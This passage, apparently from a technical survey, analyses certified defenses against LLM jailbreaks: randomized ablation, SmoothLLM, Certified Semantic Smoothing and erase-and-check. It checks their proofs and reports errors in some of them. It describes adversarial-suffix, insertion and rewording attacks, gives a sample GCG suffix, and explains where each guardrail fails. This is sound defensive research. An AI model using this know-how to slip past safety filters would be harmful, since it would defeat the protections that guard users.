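An attacker who only adds tokens can't remove the evidence. A clean draw from the longer prompt is a random draw from the original one, so clean voters still refuse at the rate a. The condition becomes a(1 − s)^h > τ, and the tolerated share is 4.6%. For random subsets, insertions are if anything easier to handle than substitutions, provided h stays the same and the voters aren't given their tokens' positions in the prompt.

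A guardrail can also keep a fixed proportion of the tokens instead of a fixed number. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) delete each element of a sequence independently with probability p, vote over many such copies, and prove a certificate that covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. If an attacker inserts t tokens, all of them disappear from a copy with probability p^t, and what remains is then distributed exactly like a copy of the original. With perfect voters and a majority rule, p^t has to exceed one half. At 90% deletion that allows six inserted tokens, whether the text has 50 words or 5,000, because the number of tokens each voter reads grows with the text. They applied the method to malware detection and certified 91% accuracy against any edit of up to 128 bytes. They also made the decision threshold adjustable, reasoning that few attackers want a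 harmless file to look malicious. Guardrail designers can use the same argument for a low τ.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ordinary text classification. They point out that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions. At a 90% deletion rate, their median certificate for spam and for one collection of unreliable news was six words, the most that perfect voters could achieve. For film reviews of similar length, at the same deletion rate, the median was two words, presumably because a review's verdict can depend on one word, while spam is recognizable from many parts of the text. Across five datasets with texts averaging 38 to 385 words, the medians ranged from two to eight words.

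### What a voter has to read

In both formulas, an adversarial token corrupts fewer votes when each voter reads less, but a voter who reads too little can't tell what the text is about. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) already showed this trade-off in image classifiers. It introduced randomized ablation, which certifies a classifier by blanking out all but a few randomly chosen pixels of an image, classifying what is left, and taking a majority vote over thousands of such copies. Levine and Feizi proved the overwriting condition above and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The second column of the table applies their formula to perfect voters, and the other figures are their results.

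| Pixels each voter reads | Most pixels certifiable with perfect voters | Accuracy without attack | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 32% | none |
| 20 | 26 | 90% | 3 |
| 45 | 11 | 97% | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 4 |

When each voter sees five pixels, the formula would tolerate many changed pixels, but the voters can't recognize a digit. With 100 pixels, almost every voter is right, but a handful of changed pixels reaches most of them. The best certificates come from sizes in between and cover changes to about 1% of the image's pixels. The attack that Levine and Feizi tried had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the 45-pixel version, nearly four times the certified number. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) later derived a stronger certificate for the same scheme and proved that it can't be improved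 much without assumptions about the classifier.

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text, hiding random words instead of pixels. On news items averaging 38 words, with 90% of the words hidden, its classifier kept 91.1% accuracy and certified a median of five changed words. About four words remain visible in each copy, and even perfect voters could certify no more than five changed words in a text of that length.

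That figure is somewhat optimistic as a worst-case guarantee. Zeng and colleagues use the milder of the two conditions, which fits attacks that add tokens, but their attacker replaces words. They justify this choice with an estimate that averages over randomly placed changes, whereas an attacker would pick the words that matter most. For five changed words in a 38-word text, the milder condition requires 90% of votes to be correct, and the strict one requires 95%.

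Their results on short film reviews were worse. With 80% of the words hidden, the classifier certified two words at 81% accuracy, and with 90% hidden they couldn't train it. They give the example of a review whose only opinionated word is "love". If voters receive fewer than half the words, most of them don't receive "love", so the majority votes without any evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

Harmful requests can have the same structure. Suppose one word, such as the name of a poison, is all that distinguishes a request from a harmless one. A vote is then useful only if the voter reads that word and no adversarial tokens. If each voter reads a fraction x of the prompt and there is one adversarial token, the chance of this is roughly x(1 − x), which is at most a quarter. A majority vote therefore can't certify such a request against even one token, however many votes it collects. Against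 a 20-token suffix on a 40-token request, the best choice of x makes about 2% of votes useful, so the refusal threshold would have to be below 2%. Few detectors are accurate enough on harmless fragments to make such a threshold usable.

Randomized masking is still popular, and *RobustMask* (2025) uses it to protect models that rank search results. Masking suits tasks in which many parts of a text point to the same answer.

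### Could a cleverer arrangement do better?

If attackers may choose any tokens, no way of assigning the same number of tokens to each voter is more robust than using random subsets. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) proves that when every voter reads at least h of L inputs, an attacker who picks t inputs can always corrupt at least a fraction 1 − C(L − t, h)/C(L, h) of the votes. A vote over all possible subsets of size h meets this bound exactly. The proof uses a greedy attack. Since each voter reads at least h inputs, some input must reach at least h/L of the voters. The attacker corrupts that input, sets aside the voters that read it, and repeats with the rest. The limit 1 − 2^(−1/h) therefore applies, approximately, to every design whose voters read at least h tokens and whose certificate assumes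 nothing else about the attack.

Whether random subsets or disjoint blocks tolerate more adversarial tokens depends on where those tokens are. If an attacker can overwrite tokens anywhere in the 200-token prompt, a majority vote over random ten-token subsets tolerates 13 overwritten tokens, with 50.2% of the votes still clean, while disjoint blocks tolerate nine. If the attacker can only overwrite one contiguous stretch, random subsets still tolerate 13 tokens, but blocks tolerate 81.

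Fewer corrupted votes also don't guarantee a larger certificate, because its size depends on the voters' accuracy too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified a median of 13 pixels with disjoint voters, compared with 10 for the improved form of randomized ablation. Each of their voters was a separate model that specialized in its own fixed set of pixels. The advantage of specializing probably doesn't carry over to prompts, because the 37th token means something different in each prompt.

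Mesterharm and colleagues warn that if a designer draws a limited number of random subsets once and reuses them, a strong attacker can learn which inputs the voters share and corrupt those. A guardrail should therefore draw new subsets for every prompt, after the attacker has submitted it.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) applies randomized ablation to jailbreaks. Its defense, Certified Semantic Smoothing, runs the model on randomly masked copies of the prompt. Every copy keeps the operator's instructions and the formatting around the user's message, which the attacker can't alter. Each copy also keeps a random k of the N tokens in the user's text. The defense hides the rest from the model's attention mechanism, so the kept tokens stay in their original positions. The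 model answers or refuses each copy, and the majority decides. Models trained on complete text do badly when many tokens are missing, so Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune theirs on masked prompts with known safety labels.

The certificate uses the formula for a clean vote, applied to the changeable part alone. A long system prompt therefore doesn't dilute the adversarial share. If the attacker replaces R of the N tokens, the number that end up in a random sample of k follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and the chance of drawing none is

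ρ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

The certified radius is the largest R for which the gap between the two vote shares is provably big enough. At the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens, the reported certified radius averages 14.6 tokens against GCG in one table and has a median of eight in another.

Neither number follows from their proof. The theorem as printed requires a gap larger than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof beneath it gives 2(1 − ρ), which is also the condition in Levine and Feizi. The printed version fails for a model that refuses every harmful request unless it sees one particular trigger token. The paper describes such a model to argue that its bound can't be improved. Without the trigger, all copies refuse and the gap is 1. With 70% of the tokens kept, ρ is 0.3 for one trigger token, so the printed condition requires only a gap above 0.4 and certifies the prompt. But when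 the trigger is added, 70% of the copies contain it, and the majority complies.

The condition that the proof supports requires ρ to be above one half, even for a perfect model. The table compares the reported medians with the maximum this condition allows. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median certified radius | Most the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
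|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The defense certifies no tokens at the recommended setting. Even the condition printed in the paper certifies at most seven tokens with the paper's 100,000 sampled copies and 99.9% confidence, so it can't produce the reported radii. The proof also covers only replacements that leave the prompt's length unchanged, although the paper describes an attacker who can insert and delete tokens too. GCG normally appends a suffix, which changes the length, so the proof doesn't cover it.

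The defense cut GCG's success rate against Llama-3-8B from 84.2% to 1.2%, again with 70% of the tokens kept. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 72.1% to 1.5%. The rate for TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to 3.5%, but its accuracy on harmless tasks was 74.3%. These are good results, and the error in the theorem doesn't affect them because they were measured directly.

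However, clean votes can't explain these results. In the running example, each copy keeps 42 of the 60 changeable tokens. Only 40 of those 60 belong to the request, so every copy contains at least two suffix tokens. But masking does damage the suffix, which survives whole in only about one copy in 8,000. If an incomplete suffix seldom works, the model will refuse most copies even though none is clean. The fine-tuning may matter just as much, since it trains the model directly on labeled harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues don't report results for the fine-tuned model on whole prompts, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of fine-tuning.

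## What does SmoothLLM's guarantee assume, and where does it fail?

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once enough of its characters change. It gives the probability that random changes will break the suffix in at least half of the copies, and it doesn't need any clean votes. Under this assumption, the defense can survive a prompt that is more than half adversarial. The guarantee doesn't apply to a suffix that still works after that many changes, however small the adversarial share of the prompt is.

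### The algorithm

SmoothLLM has the model answer N randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. Robey and colleagues replace q% of the characters in each copy with random ones, though other versions insert extra characters or overwrite one contiguous patch. A judge marks each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. If the average mark is above a margin γ, normally one half, the verdict is "jailbroken", and otherwise it is "not jailbroken". The defense then returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the verdict.

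With ten copies, the verdict is "jailbroken" only if at least six answers are jailbroken. A five-five tie counts as "not jailbroken", so the refusal threshold is five, and an attacker has to corrupt six of the ten votes instead of the five in the running example.

When the judge flags most answers as jailbreaks, SmoothLLM's last step returns one of those flagged answers to the user. Withholding every flagged answer would make the guardrail useless with the judge in the code that Robey and colleagues released. That judge marks an answer as a jailbreak unless it contains one of 13 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a normal answer to a harmless question usually contains none of them. The judge also counts a harmful answer as a refusal if it includes the words "As an example", because "As an" is on the list.

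### What it means for a suffix to be k-unstable

The guarantee covers suffixes that are k-unstable. Let G be the request and S a suffix that makes the model answer it. S is k-unstable if, for every string S′ of the same length,

the attack [G; S′] fails **if and only if** S′ differs from S in at least k positions.

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning the attack fails after any k or more character changes and still works after any fewer, whichever characters change and whatever replaces them. Real suffixes can't be this uniform. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of equal length that differ in k or more places, neither is k-unstable, because each is an altered version of the other that still works. This barely weakens the guarantee, because random changes almost never turn one working suffix into another. Suffixes that still work after many random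 changes would weaken it much more.

The proof also depends on two assumptions beyond k-instability. The first is that changing characters in the request has no effect. SmoothLLM changes the request as well as the suffix, but k-instability describes only what happens when the request stays intact. In practice, these changes could hide a word that would have triggered a refusal, or make the model misread the request. The second assumption is that the judge is right. The same judge provides the votes and determines whether the defense succeeded, so a harmful answer that it misses counts as a successful defense.

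Robey and colleagues call the first of these idealizations, k-instability, a simplifying assumption, and they introduce the formula as a way to choose N and q.

### From fragile suffixes to a success probability

Suppose the prompt has m characters, u of them in the suffix, and the defense picks M positions to change in each copy. The number X that fall in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution:

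P(X = i) = C(u, i) × C(m − u, M − i) / C(m, M).

Not every replacement alters the text. If the alphabet has v characters, a random replacement matches the original with probability 1/v. When i positions in the suffix are picked, the number that really change is therefore binomial, with i trials and a success chance of (v − 1)/v. Summing over i gives α, the probability that the attack fails on a single copy:

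α = Σ P(X = i) × P(at least k of the i replacements are real changes), for i from k to the smaller of M and u.

The copies are independent, so the number on which the attack fails is binomial too. The defense succeeds if that number is at least half of N:

defense success probability = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The published formula for α misprints C(u, i) as C(M, i), as the derivation makes clear. With the misprint, α would be below 0.00002 for every k in the example that follows, and the defense would almost never work. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, and Pratap and colleagues repeat the misprint, so anyone implementing the formula should use the corrected version.

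The attacks that Robey and colleagues generated against the model Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and their alphabet had 100 characters. Changing 10% means 16 replacements per copy. The corrected formula then gives:

| k | α (one copy) | Defense success, 10 copies | Defense success, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99998 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.991 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
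| 8 | 0.780 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 0.598 | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 0.391 | 34.4% | 21.8% |

When k rises from 9 to 10, α drops below one half and extra copies start to do harm, because a majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely on a single copy. Small even numbers of copies are a partial exception because ties go to the defender. At k = 10, two copies stop the attack 63% of the time, compared with 39% for one, but this advantage fades as N grows. Robey and colleagues plotted their formula for k = 2, 5 and 8, and with 10% changes α is above one half for all three.

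### What adversarial share the guarantee tolerates

The turning point is near the average number of suffix characters picked in each copy, which is 16 × 95/168, or about nine. As a rule of thumb, voting helps if

k is at most about q × u,

which means that the fraction of the suffix an attacker can afford to lose must be smaller than the fraction the defense changes. The length of the request has dropped out, and with it the adversarial share. In the example, 57% of the characters are adversarial, and the guarantee still holds for k up to nine.

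For a given k, a suffix that makes up a smaller share of the prompt is harder to defend against. If the 168-character prompt had a 30-character suffix, on average fewer than three of the 16 replacements would fall in it, and voting would help only for k up to three. A short suffix will often be more fragile, since it has less room for redundancy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The defender can cover larger k by raising q. At q = 20%, the defense replaces 33 characters, about 19 of them in the suffix, but it also garbles twice as much of every honest user's prompt.

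The condition is very different when SmoothLLM replaces one contiguous patch instead of scattered characters. A 16-character patch can start at 153 positions in the 168-character prompt, and it covers at least k suffix characters at 95 − k + 1 of them. For k = 10 that is 86 positions, so α is about 0.56, and for k = 2 it is 94, so α is about 0.61. The fragility of the suffix hardly matters here, because α depends mainly on the chance that the patch lands in the suffix at all, which is close to the suffix's share of the prompt.

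For patches, then, the guarantee works only when the suffix makes up about half of the prompt or more. In the running example, where 80 of 240 characters are adversarial, a 24-character patch gives an α of at most 0.37 for any k, so a majority vote over many copies would let the attack through. Scattered replacements do better because they fall on eight suffix characters on average, so voting helps for k up to eight.

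### A bound on the attack's fragility

Certificates usually describe a region around a prompt. For example, Cheng and colleagues' certified radius is a number of token edits. The defender computes it from the votes on one prompt, without knowing anything about the attack.

Instead of such a radius, SmoothLLM's theorem gives the probability that the defense stops a particular suffix, given that the suffix already works and its k is known. A defender who receives a new prompt doesn't know where the suffix is or what its k is, and can't learn either from the votes. Nine refusals out of ten show that random changes tend to break this particular attack, but the attacker might still have been able to write one with a larger k.

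To get a certificate in the sense used so far, someone would have to prove that every suffix up to a given length is k-unstable for some small k. Nobody has done this for any language model, and the proof would have to cover the model's behavior on an enormous number of strings. Pratap and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as conditional, meaning that it doesn't cover attacks that don't meet the assumption. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language are likely examples of such attacks.

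Robey and colleagues have made their claims for SmoothLLM more modest. They listed provable guarantees among the method's advantages in the October 2023 abstract, but in the abstract of the 2025 journal version they don't mention them and claim only "improved robustness".

### The original results

The evidence for fragility came from suffixes that Robey and colleagues generated with GCG, an automated search. Without a defense, these suffixes worked in 98% of attempts on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When they altered only the suffix, changing even 5% of its characters cut the success rate by at least half in nearly every test. Changing 10% brought it below 1% for some types of change.

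The complete defense did about as well. GCG's success rate was below 1% on both models when SmoothLLM used scattered replacements and more than six copies. SmoothLLM also cut the success rates of two other suffix attacks to nearly zero: RandomSearch, which improves a suffix by trial and error, and AmpleGCG, which trains a model to write suffixes. Robey and colleagues also optimized suffixes against a stand-in for the defense, but these adaptive attacks were no stronger than ordinary GCG.

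These were strong results at the time, but other defenses also stop gibberish suffixes easily. Robey and colleagues compared several defenses on another set of requests, averaging over four models. GCG succeeded in 23.75% of attempts without a defense and 0.75% with SmoothLLM. Rejecting text to which a language model assigns very low probability reduced the rate to 0.5%, and deleting every word not found in a dictionary reduced it to 3.75%. GCG's failure is therefore weak evidence that SmoothLLM would stop attacks designed to be harder to disrupt or to read more naturally.

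One of the published figures doesn't fit the algorithm as defined. With only two copies and 10% of characters replaced at scattered positions, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 13.9%. Under the rule for ties, an attack succeeds against two copies only if both answers are jailbreaks. If both were jailbreaks in 13.9% of cases, at least 9% of attacks would succeed against ten independent copies, however much the suffixes vary in how well they survive the replacements. The reported rate for ten copies is below 1%. The two figures would be compatible if the experiment counted a one-one tie as a jailbreak. Replacing a contiguous patch of characters instead gave a higher success rate with two copies, 39.8%, as one would expect if many patches miss the suffix.

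### The variant with a higher margin

Robey and colleagues also propose a variant meant to preserve the quality of ordinary answers. It sets γ to (N − 1)/N, so with ten copies the verdict is "jailbroken" only if all ten answers are jailbroken. Otherwise, the variant returns the model's answer to the original prompt.

Taken literally, this gives no protection against a suffix that works on the undefended model. If even one copy is refused, the verdict is "not jailbroken", and the user receives the answer to the original prompt, which is the jailbreak. If all ten copies are jailbroken, the user receives one of the jailbroken answers.

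The tested version must have worked differently, because GCG's success rate against it was between 0% and 2% on four models. The appendix's description has the same problem, and Robey repeats it in his thesis. The released code contains only the plain majority vote.

Swapping the two cases gives a sensible rule, which returns the answer to the original prompt only if all ten copies are answered and otherwise returns a refusal. The attack then has to succeed on every copy, so the defense success probability is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. For k = 10 and ten copies, that is 99.3%, compared with 34.4% under the majority rule. Extra copies now always help against attacks, even when α is below one half. This rule is the guardrail with a refusal threshold of one, so a single refusal caused by a garbled copy blocks a harmless prompt.

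### A version that allows for exceptions

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability directly. They ran GCG on 500 harmful requests, changed a set number of characters in the resulting suffixes, and measured how often the attacks still worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna. If all suffixes were k-unstable with the same k, the success rate would stay level and then fall to zero at k changes. Instead, it decayed smoothly. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

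attack success after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

| Characters changed | Attack success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% |
| 3 | 10.8% |
| 6 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| very many | 1.3% |

Their explanation is that the attack depends on a few critical characters. If each random change has the same chance p of hitting one, the attack survives k changes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. The fitted rate corresponds to a p of about 31%. The success rate of attacks written in ordinary language fell more slowly and leveled off higher.

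Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, given that at least k of its characters have changed, a randomly altered copy still produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε. The attack may now survive some changes, and the condition concerns only the random alterations that the defense makes. The bound on a single copy becomes

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k),

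and the binomial step stays the same. Setting ε to zero gives back the original theorem, apart from the small chance that a replacement matches the original character, which the new bound ignores. The bound also gives no credit for attacks that fail after fewer than k changes, so if the condition holds, the true α is probably higher.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra illustrate their method with an organization that wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks and accepts an ε of 0.05. On the fitted curve, the attack success rate first drops below 5% when k = 6 suffix characters are changed. The assumed prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense changes 24. At least six of those changes fall in the suffix with probability 97.8%, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. They recommend ten copies, but two are enough by their own formula, which gives a defense success probability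 of 99.5% for two copies and 99.998% for ten.

ε is too low for the attacks that matter. According to the curve, only 30.5% of the suffixes work unchanged, so most of the attacks in the average had failed before the defense did anything. Both definitions of instability are meant for suffixes that work unchanged. If the other suffixes keep failing after changes, about 14% of the working ones (4.4% out of 30.5%) still work after six changes. With an ε of 0.14, α is at least 0.84 and ten copies still give 99.8%. The case study's result still holds after this correction, but the calculation treats all suffixes as alike.

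### The problem of averaging over unlike attacks

The binomial formula applies to a single suffix with its own α. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also define ε for a single suffix, but they estimate it from a success rate averaged over hundreds of suffixes. That average can be low even if a minority of suffixes still work after most changes, and for those suffixes a majority vote makes a jailbreak more likely than using a single changed copy would.

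Suppose 90% of attacks fail on every altered copy (α = 1) and the remaining 10% fail on only 30% of copies (α = 0.3). The mean α is 0.93, almost exactly the bound in the case study. The table compares the success rate the formula predicts from this mean with the true rate for the mixture.

| Copies | Predicted from the mean | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 91.5% |
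| 20 | over 99.99% | 90.5% |
| very many | 100% | 90.0% |

With ten copies, the vote stops all the fragile attacks but only 15% of the sturdy ones, so the true rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.915. The organization in the case study would reach its 95% target with two copies but miss it with ten. As the number of copies grows, the true rate approaches the fraction of attacks whose own α is above one half, and the mean α doesn't determine that fraction.

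The mean does set a lower limit on the share of attacks the defense stops. If the mean is 0.93, at most 14% of attacks can have an α of one half or less, so a vote over very many copies stops at least 86%. With ten copies, no mixture with this mean falls below about 91.4%, so the example is nearly the worst case. But with a mean of 0.93, no number of copies can guarantee 95%. If 7% of attacks survive every change and the rest survive none, the defense stops exactly 93% however many copies it uses.

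The fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, or about 4% of the suffixes that worked before any changes, which is consistent with two explanations. Every working suffix may have a 4% chance of surviving on each heavily altered copy, in which case a vote removes nearly all of that risk. Or 4% of the suffixes may survive almost any change, in which case voting removes none of it. Some of the remaining successes may also be the judge mistaking confused answers for jailbreaks. An experimenter could tell these two cases apart by altering each suffix many times, estimating its α, and counting how many suffixes have an α below one half.

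The original experiments partly answer this question because they measured attack success after the vote. With more than six copies, fewer than 1% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 succeeded, compared with 51% without the defense. So at most about 2% of the suffixes that worked without the defense still worked with it. This makes it unlikely that a large minority of the suffixes GCG normally finds can withstand the perturbations, and it is better evidence for the defense than either formula.

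But an attacker doesn't have to draw suffixes at random from that population. In the example, an attacker who tries 20 suffixes has an 88% chance of trying at least one from the sturdy tenth, and that suffix will defeat a ten-copy vote 85% of the time.

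## What do the guarantees based on deleting tokens assume?

Guarantees based on deleting tokens assume that the harmful request is still in the prompt, complete and in order, and that a filter or model recognizes it once the adversarial tokens are gone. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, they don't assume the attack is fragile, because they rely on clean votes, meaning votes on copies with no adversarial tokens left. The adversarial share they tolerate depends mostly on how many clean votes the guardrail needs to refuse. Erase-and-check refuses on a single vote, and its certificate covers prompts that are more than half adversarial. The Robustly Aligned LLM refuses only if more than a fifth of the votes are "refuse", and at its default settings its theorem covers at most one adversarial token.

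### How erase-and-check works

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a guardrail that uses a safety filter to classify texts as harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a maximum of d deleted tokens. The guardrail refuses if the filter flags any of these texts as harmful, so it collects d + 1 votes and has a refusal threshold of one.

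In one example, Kumar and colleagues take a request for instructions on making an explosive and add the suffix "hilt thou ordinary the our tly". If each word counts as one token, the first five deletions leave part of the suffix, and the sixth leaves exactly the original request, which the filter can recognize. Further deletions remove words from the request.

The proof takes three steps. Let P be the harmful request and α a suffix of l tokens, where l is at most d.

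1. The guardrail tries every number of deletions from 0 to d, so at some point it deletes exactly l tokens.
2. What remains is P.
3. If the filter flags P, the guardrail refuses P + α.

This holds whatever α contains and however the attacker found it. If the filter's answers vary randomly, as a language model's may, the guardrail refuses P + α at least as often as the filter flags P alone.

The guardrail has to try every length because l is unknown. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a defense that always deletes the last two tokens. It removes every two-token suffix, but a one-token suffix can defeat it because the defense also deletes the last token of the request.

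The same proof works for adversarial tokens in other places if the guardrail tries enough deletions. Kumar and colleagues define an insertion attack as one where the attacker puts one block of tokens anywhere in the request, and an infusion attack as one where the attacker scatters single tokens through it. In each case, one of the deletions removes exactly the adversarial tokens and leaves P. The table gives the number of texts the filter has to check for a prompt of n tokens. The last column is for a 16-token request with 20 adversarial tokens, so n = 36 and d = 20.

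| Attack | What the guardrail deletes | Number of checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | the last 0 to d tokens | d + 1 | 21 |
| Insertion | every block of up to d tokens | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 531 |
| Infusion | every set of up to d tokens | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | about 55 billion |

A small filter makes it practical to defend against suffix and insertion attacks. Kumar and colleagues trained one from DistilBERT, a compact text classifier, and it needed at most 0.3 seconds per prompt against insertions of up to 30 tokens. Against scattered tokens, the same filter took 0.3 seconds for up to two deletions, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. At that speed, 55 billion checks would take years. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way, and they included the case to show that the method extends to it.

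An attacker can also insert several separate blocks. The number of checks grows roughly as (nd)ᵏ for k blocks, so two blocks require far more checks than one.

### The request has to survive

The certificate covers only attackers who add tokens. If the attacker also changes a word of the request, deleting tokens can't restore the original, so the proof no longer applies. The guardrail may still refuse, since a filter can often recognize a request with one word missing or misspelled. Kumar and colleagues list certificates for changed requests as future work.

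Erase-and-check can certify as many as 20 tokens under this restriction because adding tokens at the end leaves the harmful request intact. Chen and colleagues examined 50 harmful requests by hand and estimated that someone would have to remove about three tokens, on average, before the text no longer expressed a harmful intent. If the attacker can instead overwrite any tokens, a certificate can't sensibly cover more than about two in requests like these, because three well-chosen changes may leave nothing harmful to refuse.

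The certificate also holds only if the attacker adds at most d tokens. With d = 20, a suffix of 21 tokens leaves at least one adversarial token in every text the filter checks. That token may well be harmless, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

The proof also makes a smaller assumption, that the attacked prompt consists of the request's tokens followed by the suffix's tokens. A real guardrail receives text and splits it into tokens itself. Chen and colleagues note that even an extra space between the request and the suffix can change the split considerably. If an attacker adds letters directly to the last word of the request, the tokenizer may merge them with that word, and then deleting whole tokens cannot restore the request exactly. A good filter would probably flag the nearly complete request anyway.

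For role-play and similar jailbreaks, which contain no separate request to recover, Pratap and colleagues found that erase-and-check hardly lowered the success rate.

### The filter has to recognize it

For a set of requests, the theorem guarantees that erase-and-check detects the attacked versions at least as often as the filter detects the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore only had to run the filter on harmful requests without any attack to find the certified detection rate. They used AdvBench, a collection of 520 such requests.

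The first filter was Llama 2, a general language model asked to label each text as harmful or not. It detected 92% of the requests, so erase-and-check with this filter certifiably detects 92% of them under any attack that adds up to d tokens. This rate is the same for every d and for all three kinds of attack. The DistilBERT filter, trained on 400 of the requests, detected all of the remaining 120. Zero misses in 120 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training requests.

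These percentages are averages over requests that were not chosen to fool the filter. An attacker can reword a request until it falls among the 8% that Llama 2 misses, and the certificate then gives no protection. The attacker still needs a suffix that makes the target model answer the reworded request, which may be harder, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

The deletions do make a large difference when the filter recognizes the request. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack their DistilBERT filter directly. Without deletions, a 20-token suffix reduced the filter's detection rate for harmful prompts from 100% to 0%. With all the deletions, the detection rate can't fall below the rate for requests without a suffix, which was 100%.

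A version that needs less computation checks the full prompt and a random 30% of the deletions. It has no certificate, but it detected over 90% of the attacked prompts. When the suffix has 20 tokens and d = 20, only one of the 20 deletions restores the request, and a 30% sample includes that deletion only 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore have come from texts that still contained suffix tokens. GCG suffixes are fragile against this filter too, and in this experiment that fragility accounted for more of the detections than the exact recovery that the certificate relies on.

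### One refusal or a majority

Kumar and colleagues compare erase-and-check with a version that makes the same deletions but refuses only if the filter flags a majority of the texts. Suppose that, with no attack, the filter flags s of the d + 1 texts made from a harmful request. They prove that the majority version can't certify a suffix longer than

min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋) tokens.

The second term comes from counting corrupted votes. At least part of an l-token suffix remains until the guardrail has deleted l tokens, so the suffix corrupts l votes. With d = 20 there are 21 votes. A ten-token suffix leaves 11 clean votes, a bare majority, but an 11-token suffix leaves only ten, which is not a majority.

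The first term can overstate how long a suffix the majority version tolerates. If the filter flags only eight of the 21 texts, the formula allows for a seven-token suffix, but the majority version would let the request through even without an attack. At d = 20, nothing can be certified unless the filter flags at least 11 texts.

The AdvBench requests average 16 tokens. At d = 20, erase-and-check can certify a request of that length against 20 added tokens, or 56% of the resulting 36-token text. The majority version can certify it against at most ten added tokens, or 38% of a 26-token text.

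Even the 38% is unrealistic. To reach it, the filter would have to flag every version of the request with zero to ten tokens removed from the end, including the one with only the first six tokens left. The first six words in Kumar and colleagues' example are "Provide detailed instructions on making a", which could introduce almost any request. They also told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text is too short and incomplete. That instruction prevents many false alarms, but it also removes votes that a majority would need.

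A larger d can't raise the adversarial share that the majority version tolerates to one half. A request of N tokens yields at most N nonempty clean texts, one for each length from N down to 1, and a suffix of l tokens corrupts l votes. The majority holds only if clean refusals outnumber corrupted votes, so l must be smaller than N. The adversarial share, l/(N + l), therefore stays below one half even if the filter flags every fragment of the request.

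With one-vote refusal, this limit disappears because the guardrail needs only one clean vote to refuse. When l = d = 20, the attacker controls 20 of the 21 votes, or 95%, and the remaining vote is enough. At d = 100, the same 16-token request would still be refused with a 100-token suffix, which would make up 86% of the prompt. However, as with any refusal threshold of one, a single wrong "refuse" vote is enough to block a harmless request.

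Kumar and colleagues argue that this is the right choice for a safety filter, since users have little reason to disguise a harmless prompt as a harmful one. I think that's true of a person typing into a chat window. It is less true when the prompt includes a web page or email by someone else who might want the model to refuse.

### How false alarms add up

Each check on a harmless prompt is another chance to refuse it by mistake, as in the earlier example of ten detectors. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that erase-and-check would refuse, calculated the same way and again assuming that mistakes are independent.

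| False alarms per check | 21 checks (suffix) | 531 checks (insertion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 41% |
| 1% | 19% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 66% | nearly 100% |

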